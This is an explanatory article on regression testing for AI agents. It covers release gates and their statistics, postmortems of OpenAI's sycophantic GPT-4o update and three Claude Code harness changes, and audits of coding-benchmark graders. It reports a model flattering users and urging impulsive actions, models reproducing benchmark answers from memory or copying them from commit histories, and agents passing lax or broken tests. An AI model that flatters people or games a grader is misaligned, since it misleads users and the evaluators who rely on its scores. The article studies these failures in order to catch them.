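*Mutation testing* applies the same idea on a larger scale. A program creates many copies of a system, each with one small fault, and counts how many of these *mutants* a test suite distinguishes from the original. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) created 1,084 mutants of ten systems in which several agents hand customers over to one another. Some mutants lacked a handoff, an instruction or a restriction, and others had a failing tool. The researchers ran each test three times on the original and three times on the mutant, and used the majority result for each.

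The study compared three ordinary suites: a developer's quick checks, a random selection of tests and a set of end-to-end tasks. The developer's checks did best, detecting 72% of the mutants when any change in tool use, handoffs or blocked calls counted, and 56% when only forbidden tool calls counted. A much fuller suite, which exercised every agent, permitted tool, restriction and handoff, detected all the mutants.

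The ordinary suites did worst on removed restrictions, detecting only 19% to 28% of them. In the airline customer service system, for example, the agent that answers general questions is not allowed to change seats. Ordinary questions never test this rule, so the suite needs a task that asks that agent to change a seat. These percentages do not measure harm. The suites could detect a mutant through a harmless change in behaviour. Removing a restriction also did not by itself make the forbidden tool usable, and no agent changed a seat without permission.

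### Three verdicts and sequential testing

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay is a framework for deciding how many trials a regression test needs when it runs the model. Its simplest test uses the Wilson interval to compare an agent's success rate with a fixed threshold. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" if the threshold falls inside the interval. If the verdict is inconclusive, the framework refers the release to a person.

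Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its trials. The lower end of the interval is 79% after 50 trials and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. The lower end rises just above 85% after about 200 trials.

When the framework compares a new version with an old one, it fails the new version only if the drop is statistically significant and the observed drop also meets a minimum size chosen in advance. Even with many trials, this rule catches a true drop of exactly the minimum size only about half the time, not at least 90% of the time as Bhardwaj states. If the minimum and the true drop are both 10 points, chance makes the observed drop smaller than 10 points about half the time. With the number of trials that Bhardwaj's formula requires, about 40% of such drops would be inconclusive and 10% would pass. A team that wants to block 10-point drops reliably should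 set the minimum observed drop at around 5 points.

*Sequential testing* saves trials by checking the evidence after each one. AgentAssay uses a method that Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent's success rate is still 90% or has fallen to 80%. A failure is twice as likely at 80% as at 90%, so each failure adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69, to a running total. Each success adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12. With a false-alarm rate α of 5% and a missed-regression rate β of 10%, testing stops when the total reaches one of two limits:

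$$\text{pass at } \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} = -2.25, \qquad \text{fail at } \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = 2.89$$

An agent that never fails reaches the lower limit after 20 trials, and one that always fails reaches the upper limit after five. Bhardwaj says the test takes an average of 52 trials if the true pass rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%, but the paper's formulas give about 54 in both cases. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 100 for the same error rates, so sequential testing roughly halves the number of trials.

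In Bhardwaj's experiments the saving was larger, at 78%. Sequential tests always took 22 trials instead of 100, because every agent passed every trial and so the total reached the limit at the same point each time. This is close to the best possible case, and agents that sometimes fail would need more trials. The trials were also short, averaging between about 100 and 560 tokens depending on the model.

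AgentAssay can also compare *behavioural fingerprints*, which summarise each trial in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how long its answer was. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail results detected none. But success rates had stayed at 100%, so the pass-or-fail test had no drop to detect. Bhardwaj also planted no regressions, but says such experiments are in preparation. Without a known fault, nobody can say how many of the fingerprint alarms were correct, and a change such as shorter answers may be an improvement.

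The paper's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing recordings of earlier trials. Recordings can show whether an agent has broken a rule in the past, but the paper says that detecting a regression requires fresh trials of the new version. Reusing recordings of the old version at most halves the number of trials a team has to run.

### Setting the threshold of a gate

Chishti and colleagues chose their gate's thresholds by intuition, and they acknowledge that a strict threshold may cause many false alarms while a lenient one may hide serious regressions. A team can calculate both risks before choosing a threshold.

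Suppose a suite has 50 tasks and the agent has a 98% chance of success at each. The chance that it passes all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so a gate that demands a perfect score will block an unchanged agent 64% of the time. If the gate instead allows up to c failures in n trials, and the agent fails each trial with probability q, the chance that it gets through is

$$P(\text{release}) = \sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}\,q^i(1-q)^{n-i}$$

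The table applies this formula to several gates. Each missed-regression rate is the chance that the gate releases an agent whose success rate has fallen to the level shown.

| Trials | Failures allowed | False alarms at 98% | Missed falls to 95% | Missed falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 64% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 1 | 26% | 28% | 3% |
| 50 | 2 | 8% | 54% | 11% |
| 50 | 3 | 2% | 76% | 25% |
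| 100 | 5 | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| 150 | 7 | 1% | 52% | 1% |
| 400 | 14 | 2% | 10% | less than 0.1% |

With 50 trials, the team can reduce one error rate only by raising the other. Allowing three failures cuts false alarms to about 2%, but the gate then misses a fall to 90% a quarter of the time. More trials reduce both error rates. With three trials of each task, or 150 in total, allowing seven failures brings both to about 1%. Catching a fall to 95% takes about eight trials of each task.

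These figures assume that the team knows the 98% baseline exactly and that every task has the same chance of success. The chance of catching a regression also depends on how it is spread across tasks. Suppose a new prompt makes four tasks fail every time and leaves the other 46 at 98%. The average again falls to about 90%, but a gate that allows three failures will block the change every time, because there are always at least four.

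Separate thresholds for each slice are useful when a regression affects only one kind of task. In a small test of Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each, Chishti and colleagues found that code for databases and authentication remained stable between versions while structured data output often changed. But every extra threshold adds another chance of a false alarm. If a suite has 19 slices and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the gate will block an unchanged agent 62% of the time. Bhardwaj corrects for this with the standard Holm–Bonferroni method, which would require the smallest of 19 p-values to be below 0.05/19, or about 0.003, to raise an alarm. With this correction, each slice needs more trials to reveal a fault of the same size.

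### Failures hidden by a stable average

A change can break some tasks and fix as many others, leaving the average the same. If 20 of 200 tasks flip from pass to fail and another 20 flip from fail to pass, the score stays the same, but customers who make one of the 20 broken requests are worse off. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, called a prediction that went from right to wrong a *negative flip* and measured these as a share of all test cases.

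*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines six updates to small open-weight models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 points, but the new models missed some questions that the old ones had answered correctly. One question describes a teacher who gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15 apiece. Qwen2.5 gave the correct weekly income of $7,425, while the newer Qwen3 answered $2,925, the total if the weekday classes are counted for only one day.

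Losses were common in programming too. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the new model in each of the five main updates failed 10 to 17 problems that the old model had solved. The old models had solved only 43 to 125 of the problems in the analysis, so each update lost at least 8% of the old model's correct answers. Sheng and Lu define their negative flip rate as this share, which is higher than the share of all problems.

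Each model answered each question once, so some of these flips may be due to chance. Repeating a flipped task can show whether the change is real. For example, if the old version succeeds 98% of the time and the new one succeeds in only five of ten new trials, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

*MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in more than 60% of cases for some combinations of update and task. Flips were more common when the average improvement was small, so a nearly unchanged average is poor evidence that an update is safe. That figure depends partly on the measure, however, because the paper also scored summaries on a continuous scale, which is sensitive to small changes and produced many flips.

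A team can try to predict which answers an update will break without testing them all, for example by checking how confident the new model is. Sheng and Lu found that confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while measures that compared the old and new models were often more useful for code. No measure worked best for every update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three examples they highlight, because the old model gets some questions wrong that the new one answers correctly.

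### Updating the baseline

After each release, a team has to decide whether the new version's results should become the baseline. If a script updates the baseline after every release, small losses can accumulate. Suppose a gate allows a loss of up to three percentage points and each release makes the agent two points worse. Without noise, the gate will approve every release, and five releases will lower the success rate from 98% to 88%.

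Keeping the highest score ever recorded as the baseline causes the opposite problem, because that score is partly luck. If an unchanged agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will on average be 2.3 points above its true success rate. A better baseline is the average of many trials of one fixed version, which the team replaces only deliberately. Once the provider retires the model, the team cannot rerun the old version and has to rely on stored results.

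An automatic update can also record a mistake as the expected behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined this problem in ordinary software. The researchers created 60,780 mutants of code in three projects and had a language model write regression tests for faults that the developers' own tests had missed. Some of the new tests revealed the fault, but more treated the faulty behaviour as correct. In most of the proposed code changes they studied, a generated test could lock in a single mistake by the developer.

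Zhang and colleagues warn of the same risk in their own suite, since a passing test shows only that the behaviour matches the baseline. If the shop's new prompt makes the agent issue returns without asking for confirmation, and a script saves those conversations as the expected results, the suite will then pass the faulty agent. When someone later fixes the prompt, the suite will report the fix as a regression.

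## Changes that passed their release tests: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

A team testing a real change, unlike one that has planted a fault, doesn't know in advance what its tests should find, and it often learns from users what the tests missed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of this, OpenAI for one update to GPT-4o and Anthropic for three changes to the Claude Code harness.

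| Change | Released | Withdrawn or fixed | Why the tests did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's update to GPT-4o | April 24–25, 2025 | April 28–29, 2025 | No release test measured flattery |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | Anthropic saw a slight loss and accepted it |
| Deletion of old reasoning in Claude Code | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | The suite probably lacked the condition that set off the fault |
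| Length limit in Claude Code's system prompt | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | The suite was too narrow |

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The April update made it flatter people excessively, a fault known as *sycophancy*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night, two days after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began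 restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had described the mistake more simply as too much focus on short-term feedback. A system message may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying the update launched with one that had unintended effects.

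Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The update also did well in an A/B test with a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch, who said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements than to these impressions and released the update.

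Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this report is right, people inside OpenAI had identified the fault but had no score for it to weigh against the A/B result.

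No release test measured flattery, the behaviour that got worse. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged flattery. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. A test for flattery was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A simple version would present the same business plan twice, once from a user who loves it and once from a user who doubts it, and check whether the model's assessment changes.

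The A/B test was misleading because people often like flattery, so the fault raised the model's scores. The test was also too similar to the training, because OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups among its evidence that the model had improved. Testing on more users would only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. These included the March version, the baseline for the April update, which OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the March version to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. A test that only compared the two versions would have missed the sycophancy they shared. For qualities like sycophancy, a release test needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with the last release.

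OpenAI's first list of remedies included changes to training and system prompts, and more testing by users before release. In its second account, OpenAI said it would also add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and an A/B test looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers and promised to announce subtle updates. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders cannot tell how many false alarms the new rule for blocking launches would cause.

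### March 4: a loss that Anthropic accepted

On April 23, 2026, after weeks of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the agent's decline to three changes. All three were in the software around the model, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

The first concerned *reasoning effort*, a setting that influences how long the model thinks before it acts. Claude Code had used high effort for the model Opus 4.6 since February, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, and customers would use up their allowances more slowly. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4 and explained why in a message inside the program.

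The tests had detected the loss, so the mistake was misjudging what customers wanted. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default. It reversed the change on April 7.

As in the ordering agent's suite, a slight overall decline can also hide a large decline in a small group of tasks. Anthropic published no breakdown by difficulty, so this may not be what happened. But a team that plans to trade quality for speed should measure its hardest tasks separately, especially if its most demanding customers mostly bring it hard tasks.

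### March 26: a fault that began after an hour's pause

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so that its reasons for each edit stay available to the model. Resending a long history is expensive, so Anthropic uses *prompt caching*, which stores the processed input for a while so that the next request can reuse it. After a long pause, the stored copy is gone and the model has to process the whole history again.

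Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to remove the old reasoning once, before the first new request, and then go back to keeping the full history. Because of a bug, it kept removing reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The agent carried on with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing, so users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Deleting reasoning every turn also prevented reuse of the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers' usage allowances ran out unusually fast.

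The change got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic does not describe the tests in detail, but most likely none of them followed a session for several turns after an idle hour. A test for this could set the clock forward, send three messages and count the blocks of reasoning in each request, all without calling the model. It would have to look past the first message, because removing old reasoning at that point was intended.

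Staff did not notice the bug when they used Claude Code themselves. Many of them used a version meant for testing new features instead of the one customers had. An internal-only experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried versions built for outside users. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

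Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case", are ordinary for some customers. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 open when he read the postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and had recently closed dozens more. He estimated that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones (Willison, 2026). A team can find such cases by looking at how long real sessions last and how often people return to them, then include the common patterns in its test suite.

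Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. The newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about, and Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms.

### April 16: a length limit, and what ablation revealed

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

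While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran more *ablations*, tests that remove one part of a system to measure its effect. It removed lines of the system prompt and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which the original suite had been too narrow to detect. Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

Anthropic does not say how many trials it ran, or how many lines and evaluations it tried before it found the drop, so the drop could be due to chance. That is less likely because both models showed it. The line was also easy to remove, so Anthropic had little reason to wait for stronger evidence.

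Testing every line of a prompt by removing it takes many runs. Suppose a team wants to detect a 3-point effect from each line of a 40-line prompt, using a suite of 500 tasks. At the median spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of coding agents, it needs about four runs of each version. With 40 shortened prompts and the full one, that makes 164 runs, or 82,000 trials. Testing each line at the usual 5% level would also produce about two false alarms on average if no line had any effect. A strict correction for this would raise the number of runs per version to about nine. The team can reduce the total by screening all the lines with a few runs, then retesting those that appear to have an effect with fresh trials.

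Prompt lines can also affect one another. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing one line at a time can reveal such a combination, because the other lines stay in place. But it misses a problem that two lines each cause independently, because removing either line leaves the other to cause it.

Anthropic added the limit because of Opus 4.7's behavior, but it also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic now tells its developers to restrict such changes to the model concerned, and it runs a broad test suite on each model whenever the system prompt changes.

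By July, the company had made a much larger cut. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. That is encouraging, but the length limit in April had also shown no loss on the evaluations Anthropic was using then. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) records Claude Code's Cat Wu saying that the team does not have "complete confidence" that a prompt change is an improvement. A designated owner has to approve every change to the system prompt, and the team builds new tests from users' complaints, such as the agent finishing two of five parts and asking whether to continue.

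### Soak periods and gradual rollout

Anthropic also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. In a *soak period*, a new version runs for a set time with a limited group before wider release, so that slow or rare faults have time to appear. In a *gradual rollout*, the company gives a change to a small share of users and increases the share in steps, stopping if something goes wrong.

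A soak period of a few days would give people time to leave a session and return to it, unlike a test lasting minutes. But Anthropic's employees would still have missed the caching fault during a soak if their version of the program hid it, so Anthropic's plan to have more staff use the exact public version matters as much as the waiting time.

A gradual rollout also lets the company compare users who have the change with users who don't over the same days. Anthropic says it had trouble distinguishing the first complaints in March from normal variation in feedback. A randomly chosen comparison group would have helped, because a busy week or a wave of angry posts affects both groups. If 1% of sessions normally end in a complaint and a fault raises that to 1.2%, the company still needs about 43,000 sessions in each group to detect the increase with 80% power. If the fault affects only resumed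 sessions, comparing those alone is better because the others dilute the effect.

Neither method works without a suitable measure. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect the first stage of a gradual rollout, and its results supported going ahead. Anthropic releases features to employees first, which has a similar weakness. Wu told Willison that a feature must reach a set number of active users and level of retention before customers get it. Those figures show whether people like a feature and keep using it, but they may not show that the code an agent writes has become slightly worse.

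### What users found in their own logs

Anthropic's three changes affected different customers at different times, so to users they looked like a general decline. Many users suspected that the company was saving computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported Anthropic's denial a week before the postmortem. Some users tried to settle the matter with data from their own work.

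The best-known attempt was a GitHub issue that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chipmaker AMD's AI group, filed on April 2. Ben Vanik posted the analysis behind it, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1. Claude itself wrote the report from Vanik's data, but most of its main measurements are simple counts. The most striking ones measure how often the agent read files before changing them.

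| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 – February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 – March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 – March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These large differences show that the agent worked differently in these projects in March than in early February, but not why. The number of reads per edit had already fallen to 3.2 in the week of February 23, before any of Anthropic's three changes. On February 9, Opus 4.6 had moved to *adaptive thinking*, in which the model decides how much to reason on each turn. That might have contributed, but so might a change in Vanik's work. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. New kinds of tasks can change how much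 an agent reads even if the agent stays the same, so the logs are not enough to separate a change in the agent from input drift.

The early baseline also rests on little data. Most of the January logs were lost, and Vanik's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the third. The weekly number of reads per edit had also ranged from 21.8 to 5.2 before the supposed decline began. Another widely shared figure came from a script that stopped the agent from quitting early when it used phrases such as "should I continue?", which triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. The earlier zero is weak evidence because Vanik wrote the script in response to the trouble, adding each phrase after an incident.

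Vanik argued that Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning and then hidden the reasoning from users to conceal the cut. In the logs, the share of reasoning blocks that were hidden rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 58% on March 8 and over 99% by March 10–11, which fits a gradual rollout. Vanik estimated the length of hidden reasoning from the length of a signature stored with each block. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.97 when both were available. By this estimate, reasoning had already shrunk by two thirds in late February, so the later hiding could not have caused that decline. VentureBeat reported on April 13 that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the hiding affected only the display.

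InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the symptoms in the audit closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the dates support this only partly. The audit's logs end on April 1, two weeks before the length limit was introduced, and cover only the first week of the caching fault. Only the lower effort setting was in force for much of the logged period, and it cannot explain the drop in February.

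Anthropic had records that users could not check. On Hacker News, Cherny, posting as bcherny, described reading five transcripts from a dissatisfied user. The records showed that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the new default effort level as the cause. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One person replied that this made a huge difference, and another still got poor results. Anthropic's postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes, and five transcripts are too few to show how common the problem was.

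Some of the public evidence was much weaker. On April 12, the makers of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof that Anthropic had degraded it. Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one result that nobody had repeated. By that date, Anthropic had reversed the effort setting and fixed the caching fault but had not yet added the length limit. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026), Nolan cites security tests in which 52% of Opus 4.7's coding tasks contained a vulnerability, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Those tests compare two models, so they don't show how Claude Code changed during March.

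An audit of caching was more conclusive. A user analysed 119,866 requests from two machines and found that Claude Code had stored all cached input for an hour until March 5, then switched mostly to five minutes between March 6 and 8. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic engineer, confirmed that the change was intentional but disputed that it raised overall costs. After the postmortem, the engineering blog post *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) withdrew its earlier claim that the change was deliberate tuning and attributed the cache problems to the bug in idle sessions. That correction went too far, because the bug was introduced on March 26, after the cache durations had changed. Anthropic also tightened peak-hour usage limits on March 26, so customers whose allowance started running out faster that day could not tell from the date alone which change was responsible.

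## When the grader passes wrong work: audits of coding benchmarks

A passing result means only that a grader accepted the work. If the grader is consistently wrong, more trials make the score more precise without making it more accurate. Coding benchmarks are useful for studying how often graders are wrong, because their graders are mostly automated tests and several organisations have asked experienced programmers to check what those tests accept and reject.

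### Changes that pass the tests but that maintainers would not merge

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind the 120 repeated runs, with the judgment of maintainers of the projects its tasks come from. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests. Without being told whether a person or a model had written each change, they decided whether they would merge it (accept it into the project).

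METR concludes that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that had passed the grader. Some of these did not fix the problem, contained bugs or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were verbose or did not follow the project's standards.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets a corrected rate of 50%. The merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score with this correction and 35 points below without it.

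These two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers would have merged 23%, or 33% after the correction. The maintainers would therefore have declined to merge about 60% of the passing changes before the correction and 40% after it. The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected gap between 15 and 29 points.

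The false-pass rate is the share of wrong work that passes, which differs from the share of passing work that is wrong. About 33 of every 100 attempts in METR's study were good enough to merge. Of the other 67, about 24 passed the tests, so the false-pass rate was about 36%. This estimate assumes that the tests never rejected a good change. METR checked 31 rejected changes, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work, though it did not choose these changes at random.

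The rate also depends on what counts as wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis that looked only for fixes that did not work. That analysis found such fixes passing on just 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks. A team needs METR's standard if it wants code its engineers can merge, but may not need it for code that it will use once and throw away.

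METR's figures may not hold for other setups or for current models. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after review, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap also varied widely by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too lax

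OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looks at the opposite error, the false fail. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the solution that were not in the task. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the task.

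One task, from the code checker pylint, asks for diagrams that show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working solution with a differently named function fails. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one bug in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, given in its *SWE-bench Verified*. The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed, so its audit was suited to finding strict tests and would have missed most lax ones.

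Strict tests also favour models trained on the answers. The benchmark's problems and solutions are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced it around version 4.1.

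OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1% of the public set) to be broken.

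In one of the broken tasks, the instructions show a line of text that begins with a single space, while the tests require two. An agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

The two reviews disagreed most about lax tests. The engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review did so in 4.1%. A lax test is probably harder to notice, because the reviewer has to think of a wrong solution that nobody has tried yet. With a strict test, the reviewer can look at the good solutions that failed.

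Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models' score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers are right that only 66% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed faulty tasks making up at least 14% of the benchmark, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A daily tracker of Claude Code uses the same tasks, but constant faults do less harm there because the tracker compares the agent with its own past results.

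The company Datacurve tried to measure both errors in one audit. It ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and had a language model judge whether each change solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. On the newer benchmark DeepSWE (not the similarly named model), the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. These figures are less reliable than those from human reviewers because the language model judging the changes could make mistakes.

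A team can check a grader for both errors before using it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding company Cognition did this for its own benchmark. Each task's author first tries to get a wrong solution past the grader, as a lazy or hostile programmer might. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference one, to see whether the grader rejects it. A language model can adapt the tests to the agent's code before they run, so that harmless differences such as function names don't cause failures. When the agent writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the original broken code, where they should fail.

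Some of Cognition's requirements are strict on purpose. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 sends only the first line of a long warning through the new logging function and writes the rest directly to the error output. Users see the correct text, but the maintainer counts this as a failure because a later change to the logging function would affect only the first line.

### An agent that did nothing, and a grader that wanted more decimals

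The airline tasks in τ-bench include requests that the agent must refuse, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

This kind of fault can hide a regression. If an update to the online shop's agent stopped it from replying at all, it would still score 38% on a suite like the airline one. If the agent instead became too quick to refuse, it would keep all its passes on the tasks where refusal is right. The shop can protect itself by requiring a message that explains the refusal, and by running a do-nothing agent through the suite once to see how many tasks can be passed without any work.

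Zhu and colleagues found other cases among the ten benchmarks they assessed. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics chips, weak checks raised agents' measured success by 31 points.

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, had the opposite problem and marked correct work as wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. Anthropic says that one of its researchers then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", unclear instructions, and tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. With corrected grading and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

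Most of this gain came from the harness. Running the model in Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, and better grading raised it to 95%. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's leaderboard, notes that some of the regrading was manual, and it now lists the benchmark as solved. The model was the same throughout, but someone who saw only the first and last scores could easily have attributed the gain to a better model.

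### How a grader's errors change the score

Let p be the agent's true success rate, s the share of correct work that the grader passes, and f the false-pass rate. The observed pass rate q is the correct work that passes plus the wrong work that passes:

$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

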